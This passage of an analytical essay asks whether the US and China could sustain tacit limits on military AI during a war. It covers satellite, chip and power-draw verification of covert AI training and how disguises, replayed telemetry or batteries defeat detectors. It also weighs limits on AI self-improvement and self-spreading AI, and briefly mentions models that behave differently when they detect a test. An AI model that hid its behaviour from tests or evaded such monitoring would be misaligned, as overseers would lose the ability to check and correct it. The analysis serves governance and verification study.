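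In 1952 General Mark Clark, who had replaced Ridgway, turned to bombing as the way to force concessions at the armistice talks with the fewest losses to his own forces. On 11 July the UN air forces made more than 1,250 flights against Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. North Korean radio reported 7,000 casualties. Clark sent another 1,400 flights against the city in August. In May 1953 his aircraft broke three irrigation dams and flooded the rice fields below them. His air staff had calculated that breaking all twenty of the country's dams would destroy a year's rice crop.

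The sanctuary in China may have made this bombing worse. American commanders wanted to pressure Beijing but could not attack Chinese territory, so they looked for more targets in Korea. This effect is hard to prove, since the same air force had burned Japan's cities a few years earlier, when it faced no such limit. North Korea, like Ethiopia in 1936, could not strike back in kind. Its Soviet ally could have bombed Japan in reply but never did, probably because that would have exposed Soviet territory to attack.

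## Whether an enemy could tell that AI limits were being kept

China would have known within minutes if American aircraft had bombed its cities during the Korean War, and troops in the Second World War would have known within hours if the enemy had gassed them. But nobody outside a data centre can watch an AI system redesign its successor, and an enemy might learn of it only months later, when it faced better weapons or cyberattacks. Software can also change without any outward sign, so a weapon may stop keeping to a limit overnight.

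### Four ways to check a limit

Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, limits on its visible behaviour, and limits on compute.

Inspections would reveal the most, because experts could examine the software itself. But a state could update that software as soon as the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build another missile. Devices that monitored the software continuously would detect such updates, though they need further technical work. They might also raise an alarm if an army improved its software on the eve of a war, and its rival might mistake an ordinary update for a breach. Manufacturers could instead build the permitted code permanently into a chip, but a rival would still have to believe that every weapon contained the same chip as the ones it had examined.

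Monitoring devices could stay in place after inspectors left because of war, but the host country would probably disconnect them so that the enemy could not use their readings to choose targets. A neutral country might take the readings instead, if both sides trusted it.

Limits on physical features can be checked without inspecting software. Two governments worried about swarms of drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including the simplest. Several Cold War treaties used this approach, restricting whole classes of missile because it would have been harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Each side could still check for violations during a war, since soldiers would notice forbidden drones attacking them. But the limit probably would not last, because armies would have to give up the piloted drones they already depend on, and a state could quickly arm civilian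 ones.

A limit on behaviour restricts how a weapon is used but leaves each side free to own it, just as a rule against bombing cities lets air forces keep their bombers. Navies might agree on how armed robot ships should behave near other vessels and how they should give warning before firing. Enemies could keep checking during a war whether the ships complied. However, a single update could change how a ship behaves, and some of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as a role in nuclear command, have no visible behaviour to watch. Even a visible attack may not show who or what chose the target. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators had to work this out from wreckage and unexploded drones, but a planning system in a distant data centre leaves no wreckage to examine.

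Compute is easier to observe because chips are physical objects. Lamberth and Scharre think controls on chips could work even if somewhat "leaky", since a cheater would have to gather a great many chips to train a leading model. The controls do much less once the model is trained, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for training. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute required to reach a given level of accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months.

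Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced chips, which makes new chips fairly easy to track. A war over Taiwan would probably interrupt that supply. Both governments would then depend on the chips they already had, and nobody has a complete record of where those are.

### What intelligence services could still see

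The United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance with several arms treaties. They had also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Countries at war would make no such promise and might attack each other's satellites.

As long as the satellites survived, they would show the largest data centres clearly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists visible features such as the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling fans several feet across. Repeated pictures show how fast a site is growing, but they cannot show the chips inside. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the pictures did not always match what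 the companies had announced.

Cooling equipment is the best clue to an AI data center, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and the "massive chillers" are hard to hide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how it becomes a weaker clue as a site gets smaller, measuring size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

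| Size of site | Power | What a satellite would see if nobody hid it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers, odd for a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

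A government that expected an enemy to look for its data centers would try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A government could, for example, build on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Its heat would be hard to detect except in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones would detect it better, especially if countries agreed to host them, which enemies at war would not do.

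Electricity use is another clue. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They add that a state might keep a secret site off the grid by powering it with reactors like those on aircraft carriers. To look for sites on the grid, an enemy would probably have to steal electricity records, and many of the largest users would be smelters, chemical plants or cryptocurrency mines.

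It is easier to learn from sales records who owns AI chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Its survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the world total. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill many hidden sites.

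People may reveal more about a secret AI project than its buildings do. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find such projects, and estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. An intelligence service could notice when some of them stopped publishing or moved to a military site, and it could intercept their messages, much as American listeners identified the Soviet pilots over Korea. War would make informants harder to reach and far more frightened. If AI systems took over most of the research, fewer people would know about it.

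### What is running inside

An enemy that had found every large data centre would still not know what each one was being used for. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers. It also says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it" (quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). In nuclear arms control, experts can settle some disputes with a radiation detector, but Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable measurement can show that an AI system will cause harm before it does.

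Researchers have made progress on the narrower problem of telling training apart from inference, the running of a finished model. During training, thousands of chips typically calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the data center's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this steady pattern because requests to a finished model arrive irregularly.

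*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip to make 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the readings that chips report about themselves to test 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and 59 other jobs.

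| Study | Where the readings come from | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | A meter on the building's supply (simulated) | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Caught 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on one chip's power cables | Sorted training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
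| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own reports | 98.2% average accuracy | Caught 42.6% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many periods and accused a site only when the combined evidence was very unlikely to be due to chance. This cut false alarms to about one in a thousand honest sites and still caught 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day.

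Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The method that Kimpson and colleagues found hardest to catch varied how much work the chips did between pauses. In a small experiment, it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. A wartime government might accept such losses, but it would give up much of the advantage it was cheating to gain.

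These methods would help much less in a war than under a peacetime treaty, because all three need access to the site. The building's meter must take at least two readings a second, so satellite pictures and electricity bills can't replace it. The state that owns the chips also controls the software that reports on them, and could replay old readings. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also trigger Kimpson and colleagues' detector, and large batteries could smooth out the rhythm it detects. The researchers tested the detector on simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

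Power use is an even worse guide to how much computing a site has done. The energy a calculation uses depends on the numbers involved and their format, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100 chip. They calculated that in the worst case a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the format its owner had declared. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In practice they hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 only under a long list of conditions, such as inspectors being able to rerun the declared work. These figures assume that the owner has declared some work and really done it, but a country at war would declare nothing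 to its enemy.

### A busy data centre

Suppose a government halts all research by AI systems on their successors. Thousands of copies of its best model had been proposing improvements, writing code and running tests in a large data centre. The government moves them to military planning, where they read intelligence reports, compare plans and simulate battles. It has given up valuable research and wants its enemy to notice.

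An enemy watching from above would see no change, because the same chips run the same model at full load and the site uses about as much power and gives off about as much heat as before. Deliveries continue because planners want more chips too. Intercepted messages might mention the new work, but the enemy would expect a side that was cheating to plant such messages.

Even a meter inside the gate might not show whether the limits were being kept. It could show that no large training run was under way, but much AI research does not involve one. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s' worth of compute. AI systems that think up experiments and write code are doing inference, as are systems that plan battles. The army might also have innocent reasons to train models, such as teaching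 them to recognise new enemy vehicles.

The text going in and out of the model would distinguish planning from research. Scher suggests automatic filters that read this text and report only forbidden research. These could work under a treaty, but in a war the text would include the battle plans. No government would let an enemy's filter read them, and an enemy would not trust a filter the government had built itself.

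The enemy's problem can be put in numbers. In the earlier worked example, a government that saw a 20% risk of losing control of its own AI needed to be 67% sure that its enemy was holding back, which is odds of 2 to 1. Suppose it starts at 50%, or even odds, and then sees a signal. Bayes' rule gives its new odds:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if the enemy has stopped ÷ chance of the signal if it has not)**

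A data centre is equally likely to be busy whether or not the enemy has stopped, so seeing a busy one does not change the government's estimate, and it races. To change its mind, it would need a signal at least twice as likely to come from a state that had stopped as from one that had not. A government that saw only a 10% risk would need to be 97% sure the enemy had stopped, so the signal would have to be 36 times as likely.

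### Signals a government could choose to send

A promise to keep the limits would barely change an enemy's estimate of whether they were being kept, because a government that was cheating would make the same promise. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare forbidden research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and encourage their staff to report it. This should be stronger evidence, since a government that was cheating would be giving its own engineers a reason to expose it. But the enemy would know that many engineers would hesitate to report a secret wartime project, whatever their leaders had said.

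Switching off a whole data centre would be easier to see, because its cooling fans would stop and an infrared satellite should be able to confirm that the site had gone cold. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt. A country at war would give up a lot by doing this, because the chips could no longer help with the fighting. A shutdown would also be incomplete evidence, since a state with ten large sites might close the one it needed least and continue its research in another.

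A less costly option would be to keep trustworthy records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that could record their work in a form outsiders could verify. If the records covered nearly all of a data centre's significant work, its owner could show that no large forbidden job had run there. Ideally, the records would show the enemy that a job was for planning rather than research, without revealing the plan.

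Governments would have to install such chips before the war, and neither would easily trust hardware that the other had designed or could tamper with. The records would also not cover undeclared sites. Still, this signal could be stronger evidence of restraint than a promise, without taking chips away from the army. Its usefulness would depend on whether the chips could reliably distinguish AI research from other coding, which is harder than distinguishing training from inference.

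### If only large breaches matter

One reply is that an enemy does not need to catch every breach, because a few engineers testing ideas on eight chips cannot win a war. Ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones, so a state would eventually have to try them at a scale that is harder to hide. When Epoch AI launched its database of data centres, it expected the largest training run to need the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips within two years if the trend continued. That is at least 25 times the size of the hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out.

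The reply works fairly well for secret sites. It would work less well if states could spread training over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says is becoming more practical. It fails for busy data centres, because a state could devote half of its largest site to forbidden research without adding a building. The size of that breach would reveal it only if the enemy could also tell forbidden work from permitted work.

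Whether a breach matters also depends on how long it lasts. Let M be the lead, in months of ordinary progress, that would decide the war. Let s be how many months of ordinary progress the cheat makes each month, and r the number of months its enemy would need to restart its own work. The enemy must then discover the breach within

**M/s − r months.**

Suppose a research project would take 12 months at the ordinary pace, and an enemy needs three months to respond once it discovers the project. The enemy then has nine months to discover it. If AI doubles the pace, the enemy has three months, and if AI quadruples the pace, the enemy has no time to discover the project. Weak monitoring might therefore be adequate for slow research but useless for fast self-improvement.

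An intelligence service with a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project would have a 27% chance of discovering it within three months and a 61% chance within nine. The service could also watch for results, such as a sudden improvement in the enemy's cyberattacks. Scher proposes testing models for unexplained gains in ability, but inspectors would need access to the models, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. In a war, the evidence would more likely come from an attack, and by then the side that cheated might already be ahead.

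A government could give itself more time by reducing r. To do this, it could keep a research team and a stock of chips ready to restart, as armies in the Second World War kept gas shells ready to fire. But the enemy would see a team of AI researchers with a large data centre, and would have to take the government's word that they were only waiting.

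## Which AI limits could be recognised without negotiation

An enemy has to know what a limit is before it can check whether the other side is keeping to it. If the United States and China went to war and did not negotiate, each would have to guess which limits the other had in mind. Both would probably start with what the two governments had said in peacetime.

### What the two governments have said

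The clearest statement of such a limit came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but neither explained how it would put the principle into practice.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Dialogue channels were announced at the first meeting, in May, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls their promise uncertain. The second meeting, in Washington in September, produced an AI Dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication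 as soon as possible. These arrangements help the two sides communicate but don't limit what either may do with AI.

The American and Chinese governments use different words for the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump considers more accurate. China's list of the same agreements calls it AI. Trump means the whole technology, but researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. So a Chinese officer who read an American pledge about SI might reasonably wonder whether it covered drones already in service.

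The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as a rule that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thought competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

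China's account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, and no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement that Bessent described. Nine days later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

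China may have agreed in private and preferred not to say so publicly. But a Chinese commander who had seen only China's account would not know there was a rule about major attacks.

### What each side's own rules require

American policy is more detailed. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop and field them. Biden's 2022 nuclear policy review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring people to carry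 out such decisions.

China's position is known mainly from papers it has submitted to United Nations talks. A 2022 paper divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expected of them. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a lethal drone that people could switch off would be acceptable. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

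These policies overlap most on nuclear launch. For other weapons, each government's policy allows it to build nearly anything it might want, and the United States opposed the human-control requirement in the recent United Nations draft.

### Testing five limits

A workable limit would have to differ in kind from the alternatives, which is Schelling's test. A government would also have to be able to accept the disadvantages of keeping to the limit, and to recognise a breach. The table shows roughly how well five possible limits meet these three criteria.

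| Limit | Difference in kind? | Cost of keeping it | First breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | Yes | Low | Hidden until a launch, and perhaps afterwards |
| No major attack without a human decision | No | Low for planned attacks, high for fast defence | Looks like an attack that a person ordered |
| No autonomous weapons against people | Partly | High on land, lower at sea | Leaves wreckage, but open to dispute |
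| No AI-run development of more capable AI | No | Very high | Hidden in a data centre |
| No release of self-spreading AI into enemy networks | Mostly | Moderate | Leaves copies that others can study |

### Nuclear launch

The rule that no machine should be able to launch a nuclear weapon without a person's order is as simple as "no gas", because a machine either has that ability or doesn't. It is also the only one of the five rules that both governments have published in nearly the same words.

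Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands would also require leaders to give up little. They rarely want to share the power to start a nuclear war, especially with a machine. The main military reason to automate a launch is the fear that an enemy's first strike would kill the people who could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to guard against this, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. China has more reason to worry than the United States because its arsenal is smaller and American attacks on command posts for conventional forces might also cut off its nuclear forces.

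The rule is less clear about the information leaders receive. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning that an AI system had assembled from thousands of sensor readings. The president would still make the decision, but based on what the system had selected. The 2022 American review covered "informing" the president as well as carrying out the order, whereas the Lima statement mentions only the decision.

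A government could not see whether its enemy was keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands. Even after a launch, it might never learn whether a person had given the order. Reciprocity therefore does little to sustain this limit. Each side would probably keep to it whatever it believed about the other, which makes it mostly prudence rather than tacit restraint. A shared statement could still help if it made each side less afraid that a software error in the other's command system would start a nuclear war, since that fear is a reason to keep missiles ready to fire.

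### Major attacks

The rule that Bessent described fails the test of plainness because both of its main terms are matters of degree.

A government might call an attack "major" if it was likely to kill at least one person, or at least ten, a hundred or a thousand. If two governments each chose one of these four thresholds at random, they would choose the same one only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the government with the lower threshold would sooner or later see a breach where the other believed it had kept the rule. Counting deaths also leaves out a cyberattack that shuts down a province's electricity, or a thousand small drone strikes that together destroy an army.

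The word "involved" is no clearer, since a person might choose each target, approve targets chosen by a machine, watch the machine and stop it if something goes wrong, or only order the operation to begin. An officer who has to approve 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift has 36 seconds for each, and a tired officer may come to accept nearly all of them. Bessent's wording about launching an operation requires even less, because a general could comply by ordering a month-long campaign and leaving every attack in it to AI.

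Under the loosest readings of the rule, each side gives up almost nothing. Neither president wants software to start a war for him, and planned offensives take days to prepare. A stricter reading would make defence harder, because a ship may have only seconds to shoot down incoming missiles. The two sides might exempt defensive fire, but they would then need to agree on whether an automatic strike on the missiles' launchers also counted as defence.

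A breach of a limit against AI choosing targets would be hard to recognise, because a missile does the same damage whether a person or an AI chose its target. An enemy might grow suspicious if hundreds of attacks came faster than any staff could plan them, but the other side could reply that a commander had approved all the targets beforehand.

The rule on human decisions could even make accidents harder to resolve. In the Second World War and in Korea, governments sometimes preserved a limit by accepting that an attack had been a mistake. If an AI system attacked the wrong city, its owner could say that nobody had ordered the attack, but it would then be admitting that it had broken the rule, and it would look reckless. The alternative would be to claim responsibility for an attack it had never intended.

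### Weapons that choose people as targets

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. This limit would be clearer than a ban on all autonomous weapons, and it would let armies keep automatic guns that shoot down missiles and drones that hunt radars. A government looking for a limit during a war would also find this one already written down.

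A limit on autonomous weapons that target people is fairly clear if it covers only weapons that identify human bodies, but it then permits most of the killing that autonomous weapons would do, because most military targets have people inside them. A drone that recognises tanks kills their crews, and the same drone may be able to recognise a lorry full of soldiers.

How much the limit hampered an army would depend on where the war was fought. A war over Taiwan might be decided largely by ships, aircraft and missiles, and in 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described plans to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones to delay an invasion fleet. The limit would hardly affect that plan. But if Chinese troops landed, the defenders would badly want drones that could find infantry on a beach despite Chinese radio jamming. The limit would then favour the invader, and Taiwan's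 army would have to accept it while fighting for its country's survival.

A first breach would leave physical evidence. Soldiers might recover a drone with no antenna, as Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, or see drones keep selecting new victims after jamming began. The owner could still claim that a pilot had picked the target before losing contact. First use would also be harder to notice than a gas attack, because the first drone to select a human target without a pilot may look much like the thousands used before it. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the July attack, a major military power has already breached this limit.

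### AI that develops better AI

"Self-improving" may be the hardest term to define, because AI already helps to build AI. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so a rule against such help would have been broken before the war started.

A wartime limit would have to fall somewhere along a gradual slope:

- AI writes code that a researcher has asked for.
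- AI chooses which experiments to run.
- AI decides which results go into the next model.
- AI starts training the next model without asking anyone.

The last step looks most like a difference in kind, since a person either approves each new model or does not. But a hurried official could sign approvals as easily as an officer approves targets, without slowing the research. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes Xi's call at the Washington summit for "the development of AI" to remain under human control. This at least mentions development, but any laboratory with a human director could claim to comply.

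A freeze would be easier to recognise. Both sides could stop training models more capable than those they had on the day the war began, a natural focal point because the date would be obvious to both. They could still disagree about what counts as more capable, since retraining a model to recognise new enemy vehicles improves it in one respect.

A freeze would require both sides to give up a great deal, because it would preserve whatever lead one side had. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips, so Beijing might see a freeze as accepting permanent inferiority. Washington would give up the chance to turn its advantage in chips into victory. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both sides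 want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

American companies have shown that slowing down is possible in peacetime. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's work. A government at war would find Amodei's warning much harder to set aside and could order the companies to speed up again. Its enemy probably wouldn't see the breach, because forbidden research and ordinary military planning look the same from outside a data centre.

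### AI that spreads by itself

An AI system that copied itself from one computer to another would be an extreme version of a weapon that states have already used. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data. It escaped into companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, and caused damage that the American government put at about $10 billion. Unlike NotPetya, an AI system might find new ways to spread, which would make it much harder to clean up.

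The line is fairly clear between a system that copies itself onto machines no person has chosen and one that goes only where people send it. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would have stayed on the permitted side if its human operators had picked every target, even though AI did most of the work. The line is less clear when people direct an AI agent to break into one company and it copies its tools onto a supplier's computers to get there.

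Each side would lose something by giving up self-spreading AI, because such a system could keep working inside a network after the attacker had lost contact with it, just as an autonomous drone keeps flying when the enemy jams its signal. But both armed forces could still use AI for targeted hacking. They also have a strong reason of their own to be careful, because American and Chinese networks run much of the same software, and a program built to spread through one could reach the other through a neutral country.

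Defenders who found the system in their networks could keep copies and analyse them. Security companies in neutral countries would probably find copies too, so the evidence would not depend on the victim's word. Working out who had released it might take weeks. The victim would also have to consider whether the enemy had released it on purpose or lost control of it. The new AI incident channel could be most useful here. A government could tell its enemy that the release was an accident, as the Allied commander did at Anzio, and explain how to stop the system, though the enemy might suspect that the instructions were an attack.

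The moment of first use could also be unclear. American agencies reported in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had broken into the computers of American power and water companies, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future war. If a program hidden for that purpose could spread by itself, the two sides might disagree about whether China had broken the limit by planting it in peacetime or would break it only by activating it.

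Even so, this is the limit most like the one on gas. Each side could build the weapon and hold it in reserve, neither could be confident that it would decide the war, and using it would also endanger the user. Retaliation would probably have to take another form, such as an ordinary cyberattack on the power grid, because releasing a second uncontrolled system would endanger everyone further. The limit's main weakness as a focal point is that neither government's published account of the 2026 summits mentions it. Bessent discussed cyberattacks in November in terms of competition, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

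### Whether peacetime words would last into a war

Even informal statements could matter. Schelling's puzzle with the five letters suggests that a proposal can become a focal point even if nobody accepts it. Bessent's public description of the Shenzhen agreement could work the same way, since Beijing knows about it whether or not Xi agreed to those words. A tacit limit also doesn't rely on legal force, which an agreement could lose when fighting starts.

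The gas pledges specified one weapon and one forbidden act, so they gave each government clearer guidance than the term "human control", which specifies neither. More precise wording might not be enough. The rules on submarines were far more precise than anything the United States and China have said about AI, and they still failed.

In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, says the new arrangements' emphasis on working-level and military talks suggests an effort to make stability more durable. But China has refused to talk during crises far short of war, so it might well ignore an incident channel during one. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined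 a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The statement on nuclear launch would be the most likely to survive, mainly because both sides would want to follow it anyway. The rule on major attacks might also survive, because it is so loose that either side could use AI almost as it pleased and still claim to be keeping it. A limit on self-improving AI would have only one earlier statement to build on, Xi's general phrase about development.

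Before any war, the two governments could make a limit easier to recognise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a sentence that both governments published in the same words would be clearer than anything from Shenzhen. It would help most if it named a forbidden act, such as releasing AI that spreads by itself, instead of repeating that people should stay in control. Each government could then repeat it on the first day of a war, through a neutral country if necessary.

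The Treasury secretary, not the Pentagon, announced the Shenzhen understanding, but the armed forces would also have to train for it. Without practice, officers might break a limit despite their orders, as Lemp did when he torpedoed the *Athenia*.

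## Whether governments at war would act on the danger of losing control

The argument that governments would hold back out of fear of their own AI has so far rested on invented numbers. In two real cases from the Second World War, a weapon threatened the side developing it. Some physicists briefly feared that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and Japan's germ weapons infected Japanese troops.

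### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, described the meeting to Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

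J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to travel to a lake in Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates this visit to July 1943, but Bethe's date of 1942 fits better, because Teller raised the question before Los Alamos opened. Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany was also building a bomb, and they decided to continue the project while physicists worked out how great the danger was.

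The calculation compares the energy that hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation from its electrons. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and judged ignition "incredibly unlikely". In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation, making the most dangerous assumption wherever they lacked data. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could make the air that hot, according to a summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, whereas the plutonium in the first bomb was about the size of an orange. Even with such a large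 bomb, another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction, according to the same summary.

The physicists were slightly less sure than this suggests. In their report, they allowed for a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The report appeared a year after the first test. Bethe said they had settled the question before the test. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was then promoting a much larger bomb and had reason to make it sound safe by comparison.

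Just before the test, in July 1945, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). James Conant, a senior government science adviser, saw the flash last longer than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

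Germany's leaders heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, but did not get a clear answer. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into "a glowing star" but also joked about it. This fear did not stop the German project. According to Nautilus, German scientists doubted they could produce a bomb in time to affect the war.

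### How much risk Compton would have accepted

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton in a magazine, *The American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, but the passage that Inside Science quotes from Buck says three in one million.)

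This figure is unreliable. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the physicists' report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe gave two explanations that do not quite agree. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected the article. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

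The memoir is better evidence of what Compton thought. In it he says that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking the end of mankind. His condition for making the bombs is also stricter than Buck's, since it requires a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. But he was writing 11 years after the test, when he knew that meeting this condition had not required giving up the bomb.

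If a government really applied a threshold of three in a million, fear would restrain it strongly, and it would not accept even a 1% risk of losing control of AI for good. In the earlier example, a losing side would accept a risk of up to 55%, because catastrophe was only about twice as bad as defeat. For the threshold to fall to three in a million, the drop from victory to catastrophe would have to be more than 300,000 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

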